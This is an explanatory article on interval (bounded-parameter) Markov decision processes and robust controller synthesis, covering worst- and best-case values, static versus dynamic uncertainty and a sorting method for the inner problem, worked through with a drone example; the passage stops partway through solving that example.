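# Robust controller synthesis with bounded-parameter Markov decision processes: planning when transition probabilities are known only as intervals

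## Decision-making when transition probabilities are known only as ranges

A bounded-parameter Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decision-making under uncertainty. For each action in each situation, the model has a lower and an upper bound on the probability of every possible outcome, and the true probability may lie anywhere between them. Most researchers now call it an interval Markov decision process, or interval MDP. Robust controller synthesis computes from such a model a rule for choosing actions that keeps performance above a known level for any true probabilities within the bounds.

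The subject draws on control engineering, AI planning and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. It is in active use. For example, *DARSY* (2026) describes a software tool that learns an interval MDP from simulator data and returns a controller and a certified lower bound on the probability that the system completes its task.

### Markov decision processes and controllers

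The ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$, so these probabilities sum to 1 over $s'$ for each pair of state and action. The agent collects reward $R(s)$ for being in $s$. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if a drone's chance of crashing depends on its battery level, the state must include that level.

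A controller, which most authors call a policy, is a rule that picks the actions. Its choices may depend on the whole history so far and may be random. The simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state. For many objectives on ordinary MDPs, the best controller of this kind performs as well as any other controller, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of models with uncertain probabilities. Once the controller is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance.

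To compare controllers one needs a number for how well each performs. The usual one is the total reward that the controller collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. Discounting also keeps the total finite on an endless run: if no single reward exceeds 1, the sum cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The value function $V_\pi$ of a controller $\pi$ gives this expected total for each starting state, and it satisfies

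$$V_\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} P(s,\pi(s),s')\, V_\pi(s').$$

The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted average value of the states that the controller's action leads to. With $n$ states, this gives a system of $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. An optimal controller has the highest possible value at every state, and algorithms can find one in time polynomial in the size of the model.

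The job of a robot or drone is to get somewhere without hitting anything, which is often awkward to express as rewards per step. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines such a reach-avoid task by a set of goal states and a set of unsafe states. A run succeeds if the system reaches a goal state and has not been in an unsafe state up to that step. A controller's performance is its probability of success, and a designer may require a minimum. In one of the paper's examples, a simple model car must reach its goal region with probability at least 0.9.

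A similar equation covers this case. Goal states have value 1, unsafe states have value 0, and the value of any other state is the expected value of the next state, without rewards or a discount.

### A drone with two routes

For example, a drone might have to reach a goal without crashing. From its starting state $s_0$ it can fly route $a$ or route $b$, each of which ends at the goal, off course or in a crash. From off course, the drone can only fly on towards the goal, which either succeeds or ends in a crash. The operator's best estimates of the probabilities of ending at the goal, off course and in a crash are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for route $a$, and 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05 for route $b$. The best estimate of the probability of reaching the goal from off course is 0.65.

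There are only two controllers to compare, and their success probabilities are

$$\text{route } a:\; 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.65 = 0.865, \qquad \text{route } b:\; 0.65 + 0.3 \times 0.65 = 0.845.$$

Route $a$ looks better by two percentage points because it reaches the goal directly more often, which outweighs its higher risk of an immediate crash.

An estimated transition probability of 0.8 might rest on four successes in five flights or on eight hundred in a thousand, but the MDP is the same in both cases. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) warn that point estimates from data carry the risk of statistical errors, and that optimal controllers are usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) had already argued in operations research that the estimates are far from accurate in many practical problems,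 which limits the usefulness of MDPs in real applications.

Besides being scarce, data can be incomplete or wrong, as Suilen (2025) notes in *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Some systems also lack a good model because they contain black-box components or operate in unpredictable environments, as Zhang and Soudjani (2026) point out in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*.

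The drone's ranking of the routes depends on five independent estimates: two for each route, since the probabilities of its three outcomes sum to 1, and one for the off-course state. The calculation above used only these estimates, so it cannot show whether route $a$ is still the right choice if some of them are wrong.

### Chance and ignorance

The drone's future is uncertain in two ways. A gust of wind may or may not push it off course on a given flight, and the operator cannot predict which from past records, however extensive. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The operator also does not know how often such gusts occur, but can estimate this better by keeping records. This is called epistemic uncertainty. In work on MDPs, the two are also called internal and parametric uncertainty, respectively, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes.

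Badings and colleagues use a car to illustrate the difference between chance and missing knowledge. The car will not reach the same speed every time the same force is applied, because of effects too complicated to track. A probability distribution describes this chance variation well. The car's mass, however, is a fixed value that could be found by weighing the car. If all anyone knows is that it lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, they argue, there is no logical justification for treating the mass as random without further information about which values are likelier.

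The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not sharp. A gust of wind could count as either, depending on whether anyone could realistically gather enough knowledge to predict it, and Badings and colleagues concede that this may be a philosophical debate. For planning, it is enough to ask whether the operator can reduce the uncertainty before the drone has to fly.

An ordinary MDP uses exact transition probabilities to model chance in the environment. An interval MDP also models ignorance about those probabilities by giving each one a range. More data can narrow the ranges. If each shrinks to a single number, the result is an ordinary MDP, and the drone still crashes some of the time because the environment is still random.

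A planner who has a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities, can average over it instead of using ranges. In the drone example, this reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP. The drone never visits a state twice, so if the planner's beliefs about the routes are independent of those about the off-course state, the expected success probability depends only on the mean of each unknown. Averaging works well when the prior is good. Givan, Leach and Dean (2000), in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, offer the interval model for cases where no prior is available. An interval is a weaker statement than a prior because it rules out some values without ranking the rest.

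### The interval MDP

The formal definition replaces the transition function with two functions. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, write $\underline{P}(s,a,s')$ for the lower bound on the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, and $\overline{P}(s,a,s')$ for the upper bound. Both lie between 0 and 1, the lower bound never exceeds the upper, and for every state and action

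$$\sum_{s' \in S} \underline{P}(s,a,s') \;\le\; 1 \;\le\; \sum_{s' \in S} \overline{P}(s,a,s').$$

This condition guarantees that at least one probability distribution fits the bounds. If the lower bounds summed to more than 1, every choice of numbers within the intervals would overshoot. Intervals of [0.7, 0.9], [0.2, 0.3] and [0.2, 0.3] for three outcomes fail in this way, because even the smallest allowed values sum to 1.1. If the upper bounds summed to less than 1, every choice would fall short. When the condition holds, one can start from the lower bounds and raise them one after another until the total is exactly 1. The distributions that fit form the set

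$$\Delta(s,a) = \Big\{\, p \;:\; \sum_{s' \in S} p(s') = 1 \;\text{ and }\; \underline{P}(s,a,s') \le p(s') \le \overline{P}(s,a,s') \text{ for all } s' \,\Big\}.$$

For the drone, suppose the operator will commit to no more than the following.

| State and action | Goal | Off course | Crash | Sum of lower bounds | Sum of upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, route $a$ | [0.5, 0.9] | [0.05, 0.3] | [0.05, 0.3] | 0.6 | 1.5 |
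| $s_0$, route $b$ | [0.6, 0.7] | [0.2, 0.4] | [0.02, 0.1] | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| off course, fly on | [0.5, 0.8] | – | [0.2, 0.5] | 0.7 | 1.3 |

All the earlier point estimates lie inside these intervals. The intervals for route $a$ are mostly wider, so the operator knows less about the route that looked better.

Because probabilities must sum to 1, some interval bounds may be unreachable. On route $b$, the upper bound for going off course is 0.4, but the goal has probability at least 0.6 and a crash at least 0.02, which leaves at most 0.38. So the extremes of an interval MDP cannot be found by looking at each bound separately. Geometrically, each $\Delta(s,a)$ is a polytope (a flat-sided shape), the intersection of the box of intervals with the plane of valid distributions. It is a pentagon for route $a$, a parallelogram for route $b$, and a line segment for the off-course state.

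An interval MDP thus stands for a set of ordinary MDPs. In *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) state that an ordinary MDP belongs to the set if it has the same states and actions and its rewards and probabilities all lie within the bounds. Choosing one distribution from $\Delta(s,a)$ for every state and action gives a member. For the drone, this means choosing one point in the pentagon, one in the parallelogram and one on the segment, which can be done in infinitely many ways. The MDP of point estimates is one member of the set. If the lower and upper bounds coincide everywhere, the set has a single member and the model is an ordinary MDP.

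A controller therefore has a range of values at each state, one for each MDP in the set. A designer who wants a single figure has to choose between the worst case and the best case.

Definitions vary a little between authors. The original one allows intervals for the rewards too, though most later work uses fixed rewards. Bahmani and colleagues allow a transition's lower bound to be zero, as in [0, 0.3], whereas Suilen and colleagues require a lower bound above zero for every transition that exists. A zero lower bound leaves it uncertain whether the transition can happen, which complicates the computations. All the drone's lower bounds are positive, so it satisfies either definition.

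Writing such a model down for a computer takes little effort. In PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, a user simply puts intervals where the probabilities would go, as the manual page *Uncertain Models* explains. With the states numbered 0 for the start, 1 for off course, 2 for the goal and 3 for a crash, route $a$ becomes one line:

`[a] s=0 -> [0.5,0.9]:(s'=2) + [0.05,0.3]:(s'=1) + [0.05,0.3]:(s'=3);`

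### Origins of the model

Researchers have studied uncertain transition probabilities for nearly as long as they have studied MDPs. Silver (1963) wrote *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* as a technical report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) set out two approaches that are still the main ones. One is Bayesian and places a prior on the unknown probabilities. The other treats the problem as a game in which a second player chooses the probabilities, either to hinder the controller or to help it.

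White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, describe what the planner knows about each distribution with a finite set of linear inequalities. They thought this suited both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood. Intervals are a special case, with two inequalities per transition. The general form can also relate probabilities to each other, for instance by stating that a crash is at most half as likely as going off course, which separate intervals cannot express.

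A parallel line of work began in the theory of concurrent systems. Jonsson and Larsen (1991), in *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, labelled transitions with sets of allowed probabilities to specify acceptable systems. A range in their work is a tolerance, so any system whose probabilities stay within it meets the specification. Interval Markov chains, which are interval MDPs without a choice of actions, descend from this work. The mathematics is close to that used in planning, although Jonsson and Larsen's ranges don't represent uncertainty about the true probabilities.

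Givan, Leach and Dean introduced the name "bounded-parameter Markov decision process" in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, a Brown University technical report from May 1997. They intended the model both for decision processes with unknown parameters and for making large MDPs smaller by merging states. The longer journal version of 2000 presents the model as an efficiently solvable special case of the broader class of MDPs with imprecise parameters.

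A companion paper, *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997), works out the merging of states for an MDP with far too many to solve directly. It groups the states into blocks, and two states may share a block only if their rewards, and their probabilities of moving to each block, differ by at most a tolerance $\epsilon$. Each block becomes one state of a smaller model, with intervals that cover the variation inside the block. Suppose "off course" in the drone example covers several positions, whose chances of reaching the goal range from 0.5 to 0.8. Merging them produces the interval [0.5, 0.8] and requires a tolerance of at least 0.3. A larger $\epsilon$ gives a smaller model but wider intervals, while $\epsilon = 0$ gives an ordinary MDP with the same solutions as the original.

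Dean and colleagues show that the value bounds and controllers computed from the merged model hold for the large MDP, even though that MDP has different states and so is not a member of the set the merged model represents. The designer knew the exact probabilities and gave them up to get a smaller problem, so the intervals here have little to do with missing data. Splitting the block would narrow the range, but further test flights would not. Both uses of intervals are still found in current practice, where the intervals come from statistics on observed transitions, from dividing a continuous state space into regions, or often from both.

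## Worst-case and best-case readings of the model

### A range of values for one controller

A system has two states, A and B. It moves from A to B with probability $p$ and otherwise stays in A, and it always returns from B to A. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in B and nothing in A, with a discount factor of 0.9. The designer knows only that $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Each state has a single action, so only one controller exists, but its value depends on $p$. If $p = 0.2$, the value is about 1.53 at A and 2.37 at B. If $p = 0.8$, it is about 4.19 at A and 4.77 at B.

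Dean and colleagues describe this as a window of possible values. For a controller $\pi$ in an interval MDP, the window at state $s$ is

$$\hat V_\pi(s) = \Big[\, \min_{M} V_{\pi,M}(s),\; \max_{M} V_{\pi,M}(s) \,\Big],$$

where $M$ ranges over the ordinary MDPs in the set and $V_{\pi,M}$ is the value function of $\pi$ in $M$. In *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean call a function that assigns such an interval to each state an interval value function. It is sound if its intervals contain the controller's value in every MDP in the set. Assigning [0, 10] to both A and B would be sound, since no total can exceed 10 at this discount factor, but it would be no help to anyone. The windows [1.53, 4.19] and [2.37, 4.77] are the narrowest sound ones, because some value of $p$ attains each endpoint.

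Like the probability intervals, a window does not rank the values inside it, so its midpoint is not a best guess.

### Ranking controllers by their windows

When several controllers are available, their windows may overlap, and overlapping intervals have no natural order. Givan, Leach and Dean define two orderings, which Wu and Koutsoukos restate as follows:

$$[l_1,u_1] \preceq_{\text{pes}} [l_2,u_2] \iff l_1 < l_2 \;\text{ or }\; (l_1 = l_2 \text{ and } u_1 \le u_2),$$

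$$[l_1,u_1] \preceq_{\text{opt}} [l_2,u_2] \iff u_1 < u_2 \;\text{ or }\; (u_1 = u_2 \text{ and } l_1 \le l_2).$$

The pessimistic ordering compares lower ends and uses upper ends only to break ties. The optimistic ordering does the reverse. For example, three controllers for a reach-avoid task might have these success probabilities:

| Controller | Worst case | Best case | Pessimistic rank | Optimistic rank |
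|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.95 | 3 | 1 |

X and Y have the same worst case, so the pessimistic ordering ranks Y higher because its best case is better. Breaking ties this way does not reduce guaranteed performance. When the intervals are very wide, however, every controller may have a worst-case success probability of zero. The pessimistic ordering then ranks them entirely by their best cases, which is not what a cautious designer wants.

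Both orderings compare windows without regard to which MDP produces each endpoint. Suppose one controller succeeds with probability $q$ and another with probability $0.9q$, where $q$ is the same unknown number between 0.5 and 0.8. Their windows, [0.5, 0.8] and [0.45, 0.72], overlap, but the first controller is better for every value of $q$. Both orderings correctly rank it higher, but the example shows that windows can overlap even when the choice between two controllers does not depend on the unknown probabilities.

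Many later authors use a single number per state. *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2023), for instance, defines the pessimistic value function as the lowest value of the pessimistic optimal controller over all MDPs in the set, and the optimistic value function as the highest value of the optimistic optimal controller.

### One worst MDP for all states

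The definition of the window takes a separate minimum at each state, so it does not by itself guarantee that the same MDP is worst for a start in A and for a start in B. If the worst MDPs differed, the lower ends would belong to different MDPs, and no equation would connect them.

Givan, Leach and Dean proved that, for any fixed controller, the set contains a single MDP that gives the lowest value at every state, and one that gives the highest. In the example, $p = 0.2$ is worst at both A and B, and $p = 0.8$ is best at both.

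The result depends on the intervals for different states being independent of each other. We can compute the controller's values in any MDP in the set. If a state has another allowed distribution with a lower average next value, switching to it lowers that state's value. Every other state's value falls or stays the same, since it depends on the values of the states that follow. The switch doesn't change which distributions are allowed at other states, so lowering one state's value never requires raising another's.

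A weighted average over a polytope is lowest at a corner, and each polytope has finitely many corners, so the switching can stop after finitely many steps. The values then satisfy

$$\underline V_\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma \min_{p \in \Delta(s,\pi(s))} \sum_{s' \in S} p(s')\, \underline V_\pi(s').$$

This is the ordinary MDP value equation with a minimum added. When the discount factor is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, so the switching ends at the same values from any starting point.

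The equation makes the computation feasible because each minimum involves the distributions for only one state. For a model with 100 states whose polytopes have five corners each, a search through all combinations of corners would evaluate $5^{100}$ (about $10^{70}$) MDPs. The equation replaces that search with 100 small minimisation problems, which a program solves repeatedly until the values converge.

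Researchers call uncertainty rectangular if the choice of distribution for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. Interval MDPs have this property by construction. Without it, there may be no single MDP that is worst for every starting state. For example, if one state leads to the goal with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$, a low $q$ is worst when starting from the first state but best when starting from the second.

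### A guarantee and a ceiling

So far the controller has been fixed. Letting it vary gives two quantities for each state:

$$\underline V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{M} V_{\pi,M}(s), \qquad \overline V(s) = \max_{\pi} \max_{M} V_{\pi,M}(s).$$

The max-min value $\underline V$ is the best performance a designer can guarantee, and a controller that attains it is called robust. Dean and colleagues identify a pessimistic model, the MDP in the set whose optimal value is lowest at every state. They show that this model's optimal controller achieves at least that value in every MDP in the set, and that no other controller has a higher lower bound.

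No controller can achieve a value higher than the max-max value $\overline V$ in any MDP in the set. Therefore, if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the optimal value in the true MDP, which the designer cannot compute, lies between $\underline V$ and $\overline V$.

Suppose a task requires a success probability of at least 0.9, as the model car's does. If $\underline V$ at the starting state is 0.92, the robust controller meets the requirement whatever the true probabilities are within their intervals. If $\overline V$ is 0.85, no controller can meet it, and narrowing the intervals with more data would not help, so the designer would have to change the system or the task. If $\underline V$ is 0.7 and $\overline V$ is 0.95, whether the requirement can be met depends on the true probabilities, and narrower intervals might give an answer.

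The ceiling is a poor guide to how well the optimistic controller will do. Suppose a robot can reach a goal by action $x$, which succeeds with a probability in [0.1, 0.9], or by action $y$, which succeeds with a probability in [0.6, 0.7]. Max-min selects $y$, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.6. Max-max selects $x$ for its ceiling of 0.9, even though $x$ may succeed only one time in ten. A success probability above 0.7 is possible only with $x$, so a designer who wants one must give up the guarantee of 0.6.

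If the target is something to avoid, such as a crash, the controller minimises the probability of reaching it, and the guarantee comes from maximising that probability over the MDPs in the set. Software therefore lets the user choose minimisation or maximisation separately for the controller and the transition probabilities. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents one such package for solving interval MDPs, which uses "optimistic" for the maximum over the transition probabilities, even though that maximum is the bad case for a crash. A user who wants a safety guarantee has to check the direction rather than rely on the label.

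Computing the upper bound is an ordinary optimisation problem, because a single decision-maker can be treated as choosing both the actions and the probabilities. Computing the lower bound means solving a game between a controller that chooses the actions and an opposing environment that chooses the probabilities. *Satisfiability Bounds for $\omega$-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses this difference for tasks over unending runs, such as returning repeatedly to a charging station. It solves the game for the lower bound. For the upper bound, it lets the controller choose the probabilities too and solves the resulting MDP with standard methods.

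### Optimism as a rule for exploration

Acting on the best case is a sensible way to learn. A robot that always takes action $y$ for its better worst case never learns how often $x$ succeeds. Taking $x$ for its higher upper bound lets the robot find out. If the true probability that $x$ succeeds is 0.3, repeated attempts lower the upper bound for $x$ until it falls below that of $y$, and the robot switches. If the true probability is 0.9, the robot has found the better action.

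*An Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) analyses MBIE, a learning algorithm that counts the observed transitions for each state and action and places a confidence region around the observed frequencies. These regions shrink as data accumulate. MBIE computes the max-max values over all MDPs within the regions and takes the action with the highest value.

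As long as the true MDP lies within the regions, the optimistic value is at least as high as the true optimal value. An agent that achieves about the optimistic value is therefore close to optimal. If the agent falls well short, it must be visiting states and actions whose true distributions differ from the optimistic ones, and the data from those visits correct the optimistic distributions. Strehl and Littman showed that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent is more than a chosen margin below optimal is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

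UCRL2, from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), applies the same principle in episodes. It computes an optimistic controller, follows it without changes, and computes a new one when the number of visits to some state and action has doubled. With high probability, its total reward after $T$ steps falls short of the optimal controller's by at most about

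$$D\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T},$$

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The average shortfall per step thus shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many steps halve it.

The diameter $D$ of the MDP limits where this works. It is the longest average travel time from one state to another, when each trip uses the controller that is fastest for it. If a drone can crash and never fly again, no controller leads out of the crash state, so the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Optimism suits simulators and systems that can recover from their mistakes, but it is a poor rule for the first flights of an expensive aircraft.

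Both algorithms limit the total deviation of a whole distribution from the observed frequencies. They therefore don't use interval MDPs in the strict sense, which limit each probability separately. Suilen and colleagues call models with a limit on total deviation $L_1$-MDPs. The max-max calculation has the same form in both kinds of model.

### Nature as a second player

Researchers often describe the worst case as a game in which an imagined opponent, nature, picks the probabilities. As Suilen and colleagues describe it, the controller picks an action $a$ in state $s$, and the game moves to an intermediate state that records the pair $(s,a)$. Nature then picks a distribution from $\Delta(s,a)$, and chance draws the next state from it. The controller tries to maximise the total reward, and nature tries to minimise it. In the best-case reading, nature has the same aim as the controller. Once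 both have fixed their rules for choosing, the model becomes a Markov chain.

Nature can choose the transition probabilities within their intervals, but not the outcome of each step. In the two-state system, it can set $p$ to 0.2, but chance still determines whether the system moves to B on a particular step. A worst-case success probability of 0.6 therefore means that the controller has a 60% chance of success under the least favorable transition probabilities the intervals allow.

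The usual rules give nature an information advantage. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes an adversary who sees the controller before choosing the probabilities. In the turn-by-turn game, nature also sees each action before it picks a distribution. One might expect an adversary with less information to do less damage.

In an interval MDP this makes no difference. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, proved that the value of the game is the same whether the controller commits itself first, nature does, or they alternate. In symbols,

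$$\max_{\pi} \min_{M} V_{\pi,M}(s) = \min_{M} \max_{\pi} V_{\pi,M}(s).$$

Nature gains no advantage from seeing the action before choosing the transition probabilities, because each action has its own intervals. It can choose a worst distribution for every action independently and in advance, and the action taken only determines which one applies.

Whether nature sees the agent's action does matter if the probabilities for two actions in the same state are tied together. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which one unknown number between 0.1 and 0.9 governs both actions, $a$ and $b$. If nature sees the action, it picks the worst value for the agent, which is 0.9 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, and the expected reward is 55 either way. If nature does not see the action, its best choice is 0.5, and the expected reward is 75. The agent has to randomise to get this higher reward, because nature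 knows the controller and could predict a fixed action.

The model assumes that the controller observes the current state exactly, unlike models with partial observability. The controller observes the next state but not the distribution that nature picked.

### Fixed and changing probabilities

The definition of the window assumes that one MDP in the set is the true one and stays true throughout the run. The turn-by-turn game seems to assume otherwise, since nature moves again whenever the system returns to a state. Iyengar calls the first model static uncertainty, where nature must use the same distribution each time a state and action recur, and the second dynamic uncertainty, where it may choose a new distribution at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui call them stationary and time-varying.

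Sources define rectangularity differently. Iyengar's definition includes dynamic uncertainty, meaning that nature's choice at one time places no limit on any later choice. Suilen and colleagues treat rectangularity and dynamic uncertainty as separate properties, so a model can have independent intervals for every state and action while nature must still keep its choices fixed.

A dynamic nature can choose the same transition probabilities at every visit to a state, so it can do everything a static nature can. The worst case under dynamic uncertainty is therefore never better for the controller than under static uncertainty, and it might be much worse. For the drone, the two worst cases are the same because it never visits a state twice.

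For discounted rewards, static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst-case values whenever the controller applies the same rule at every step, as Iyengar proved. Against such a controller, a dynamic nature's worst-case values also satisfy the equation for $\underline V_\pi$ above. At each state, the worst distribution is the one with the lowest average next value. Because the run has no end, the future looks the same at every visit, apart from a discount that scales everything equally, so the same distribution is worst each time. If nature fixes that distribution permanently, as static uncertainty requires, the values of the resulting MDP satisfy the same equation. That equation has only one solution, so nature gains nothing from being able to change distributions between visits.

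In the two-state system, B is worth more than A, so the worst case makes moving to B as unlikely as possible. Nature therefore chooses $p = 0.2$ on every visit to A, whether or not it must use the same value each time.

The same holds for the probability of ever reaching a goal. Without a discount the equation can have several solutions, so this case needs a different proof. Once the controller is fixed, only nature makes decisions, in an ordinary MDP whose actions are the corners of each polytope. Nature can minimise the probability of reaching the goal without memory, by making one fixed choice per state, which is what static uncertainty allows. Suilen and colleagues mention a corresponding published result for interval Markov chains.

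The agreement breaks down when the task depends on the time. Suppose the two-state system starts in A, and the designer wants it to be in B at exactly step 2. A system that moves to B at step 1 is back in A at step 2, so it succeeds only if it stays in A at first and then moves. If nature uses $p_1$ for the first step and $p_2$ for the second, the probability of success is

$$(1-p_1)\,p_2.$$

Under static uncertainty, $p_1 = p_2 = p$, and $p(1-p)$ is lowest at the two ends of the interval, where it is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Under dynamic uncertainty, the worst case is $p_1 = 0.8$, which makes the system likely to move to B too early, followed by $p_2 = 0.2$, which makes it likely to stay in A if it is still there. This gives $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, a quarter of the static guarantee.

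The best cases differ as well. A helpful dynamic nature picks $p_1 = 0.2$ and $p_2 = 0.8$, for a success probability of 0.64. A helpful static nature can do no better than $p = 0.5$, for 0.25:

| Probability of being in B at exactly step 2 | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Static: $p$ stays the same | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Dynamic: $p$ may change | 0.04 | 0.64 |

A deadline alone does not cause the difference. The probability of visiting B at least once within two steps is $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. This is lowest when both $p_1$ and $p_2$ are as low as possible, so the worst case is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ under either reading. The readings give different worst cases for "exactly step 2" because the worst case there combines a high $p$ at one visit to A with a low $p$ at the next.

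The static best case of 0.25 also shows why static problems can be hard to compute. It occurs at the middle of the interval, so checking only the endpoints would miss it. With longer runs and more states, the success probability becomes a polynomial in many unknowns, and the step-by-step equation no longer applies. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that the static game with a finite horizon seems hard to solve, whereas a variant of ordinary dynamic programming solves the dynamic one. They proved that for discounted costs the gap between the two shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, at a rate set by the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, fifty more steps multiply the bound on the gap by $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005.

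In a static environment, a controller that remembers past transitions could learn the fixed probabilities and adapt. Iyengar points out that a controller that applies one unchanging rule is not optimal against a static adversary. A robust controller of that kind still attains the max-min value, and learning cannot raise that value because the fixed model may be the pessimistic one, in which the robust controller is already optimal. Learning helps in the other MDPs in the set. For example, the robot with actions $x$ and $y$ could try $x$ a few dozen times and switch to it for good if it turned out to succeed nine times in ten.

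### Choosing between the readings

Static uncertainty fits an environment that is unknown but does not change. The car of unknown mass weighs the same at every step, so it would be odd to plan as if it were heavy when it brakes and light when it needs grip. Iyengar considers the dynamic model inappropriate when the transition probabilities are fixed and the decision-maker can only estimate them to within a set.

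Dynamic uncertainty fits an environment that drifts, for example because the wind changes during a flight or the motors wear out. This model of drift is pessimistic because it lets the probabilities jump from one end of an interval to the other between two steps, at the worst possible moment. Real wear is slower and does not depend on what the controller is doing.

The dynamic reading also fits intervals that come from merging states. A system may be in a different original state each time it enters the merged one, so the transition probability can change from visit to visit even though the environment hasn't changed. A static guarantee for the merged model could then be wrong. If the example were a merged model, the system's chance of being in B at exactly step 2 could be as low as 0.04.

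Nilim and El Ghaoui explain that accurate confidence sets are much easier to build from data if the process does not change over time, but the dynamic game is the one that can be solved. They therefore estimate the sets under the static assumption and plan under the dynamic one. For a fixed environment this is conservative, since the dynamic worst case is never better than the static one. The two worst cases are equal for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon and for eventually reaching a goal, but they can differ for other tasks. For example, a designer who needed a probability of 0.1 of being in B at exactly step 2 would reject a system that achieves at least 0.16 in a fixed environment.

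The same procedure is less reliable when the environment drifts, because intervals estimated from last month's flights describe last month's probabilities. The dynamic guarantee covers later changes only if the probabilities stay within those intervals.

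## Computing a robust controller

The worst-case value of a fixed controller satisfies the ordinary value equation with a minimum added. To find a robust controller, one must also choose the best action in each state, which adds a maximum:

$$\underline V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a \in A}\; \min_{p \in \Delta(s,a)} \sum_{s' \in S} p(s')\, \underline V(s').$$

This is the robust Bellman equation. Without the minimum, it is the equation Richard Bellman gave for ordinary MDPs in the 1950s. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the equation for the best-case value $\overline V$.

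Nature must choose a distribution for every state and action at once. Suilen and colleagues show that, because the uncertainty is rectangular, this problem splits into a separate one for each state and action. Each of these, called an inner problem, is to find the distribution within the intervals that gives the lowest average value, given the current values of the next states. How fast a program can compute a robust controller depends mostly on how fast it can solve the inner problems.

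### Solving the inner problem by sorting

The inner problem is a small linear program, so any general-purpose solver could handle it. For intervals there is a much simpler method:

1. Sort the possible next states from the lowest value to the highest.
2. Give each one its lower bound. The lower bounds usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the budget.
3. Go down the list and raise each probability to its upper bound, until the budget runs out.

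The state at which the budget runs out may end up between its bounds. All the states before it are at their upper bounds, and all those after it are at their lower bounds. If $s_1, s_2, \dots$ is the sorted list, $g_i$ is the width of the interval for $s_i$, and $B$ is the budget, the result is

$$p(s_i) = \underline P(s,a,s_i) + \min\Big\{ g_i,\; \max\big\{0,\; B - \textstyle\sum_{j<i} g_j \big\} \Big\}.$$

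No valid distribution gives the controller a lower average value than the one the method builds. Suppose a valid distribution gives one state less probability than its upper bound and a higher-valued state more than its lower bound. Moving a little probability from the higher-valued state to the lower-valued one keeps the total at 1 and lowers the average. Repeating such moves until no such pair is left produces the method's distribution, up to ties, which do not affect the average.

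For $n$ possible next states, sorting takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations and distributing the budget takes on the order of $n$. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for a general linear-programming solver as about $n^{3.5}$ operations, multiplied by the number of digits in the input. A program can save more time by sorting all the states once per round and using that order for every inner problem, as the algorithm in *Interval Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Action-Spaces* (2022) does. This helps most when each action can lead to a large share of the states.

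For the best case, sort from the highest value to the lowest and leave the rest unchanged.

### The drone's two routes, solved

For the drone, the goal has value 1 and a crash has value 0, so being off course has a value between the two. The worst-case order is therefore crash, off course, goal.

From the off-course state, the lower bounds are 0.2 for a crash and 0.5 for the goal, which leaves 0.3 of the probability to assign. The crash comes first, so all 0.3 is assigned to it. Both outcomes then have probability 0.5, and the off-course state has value 0.5.

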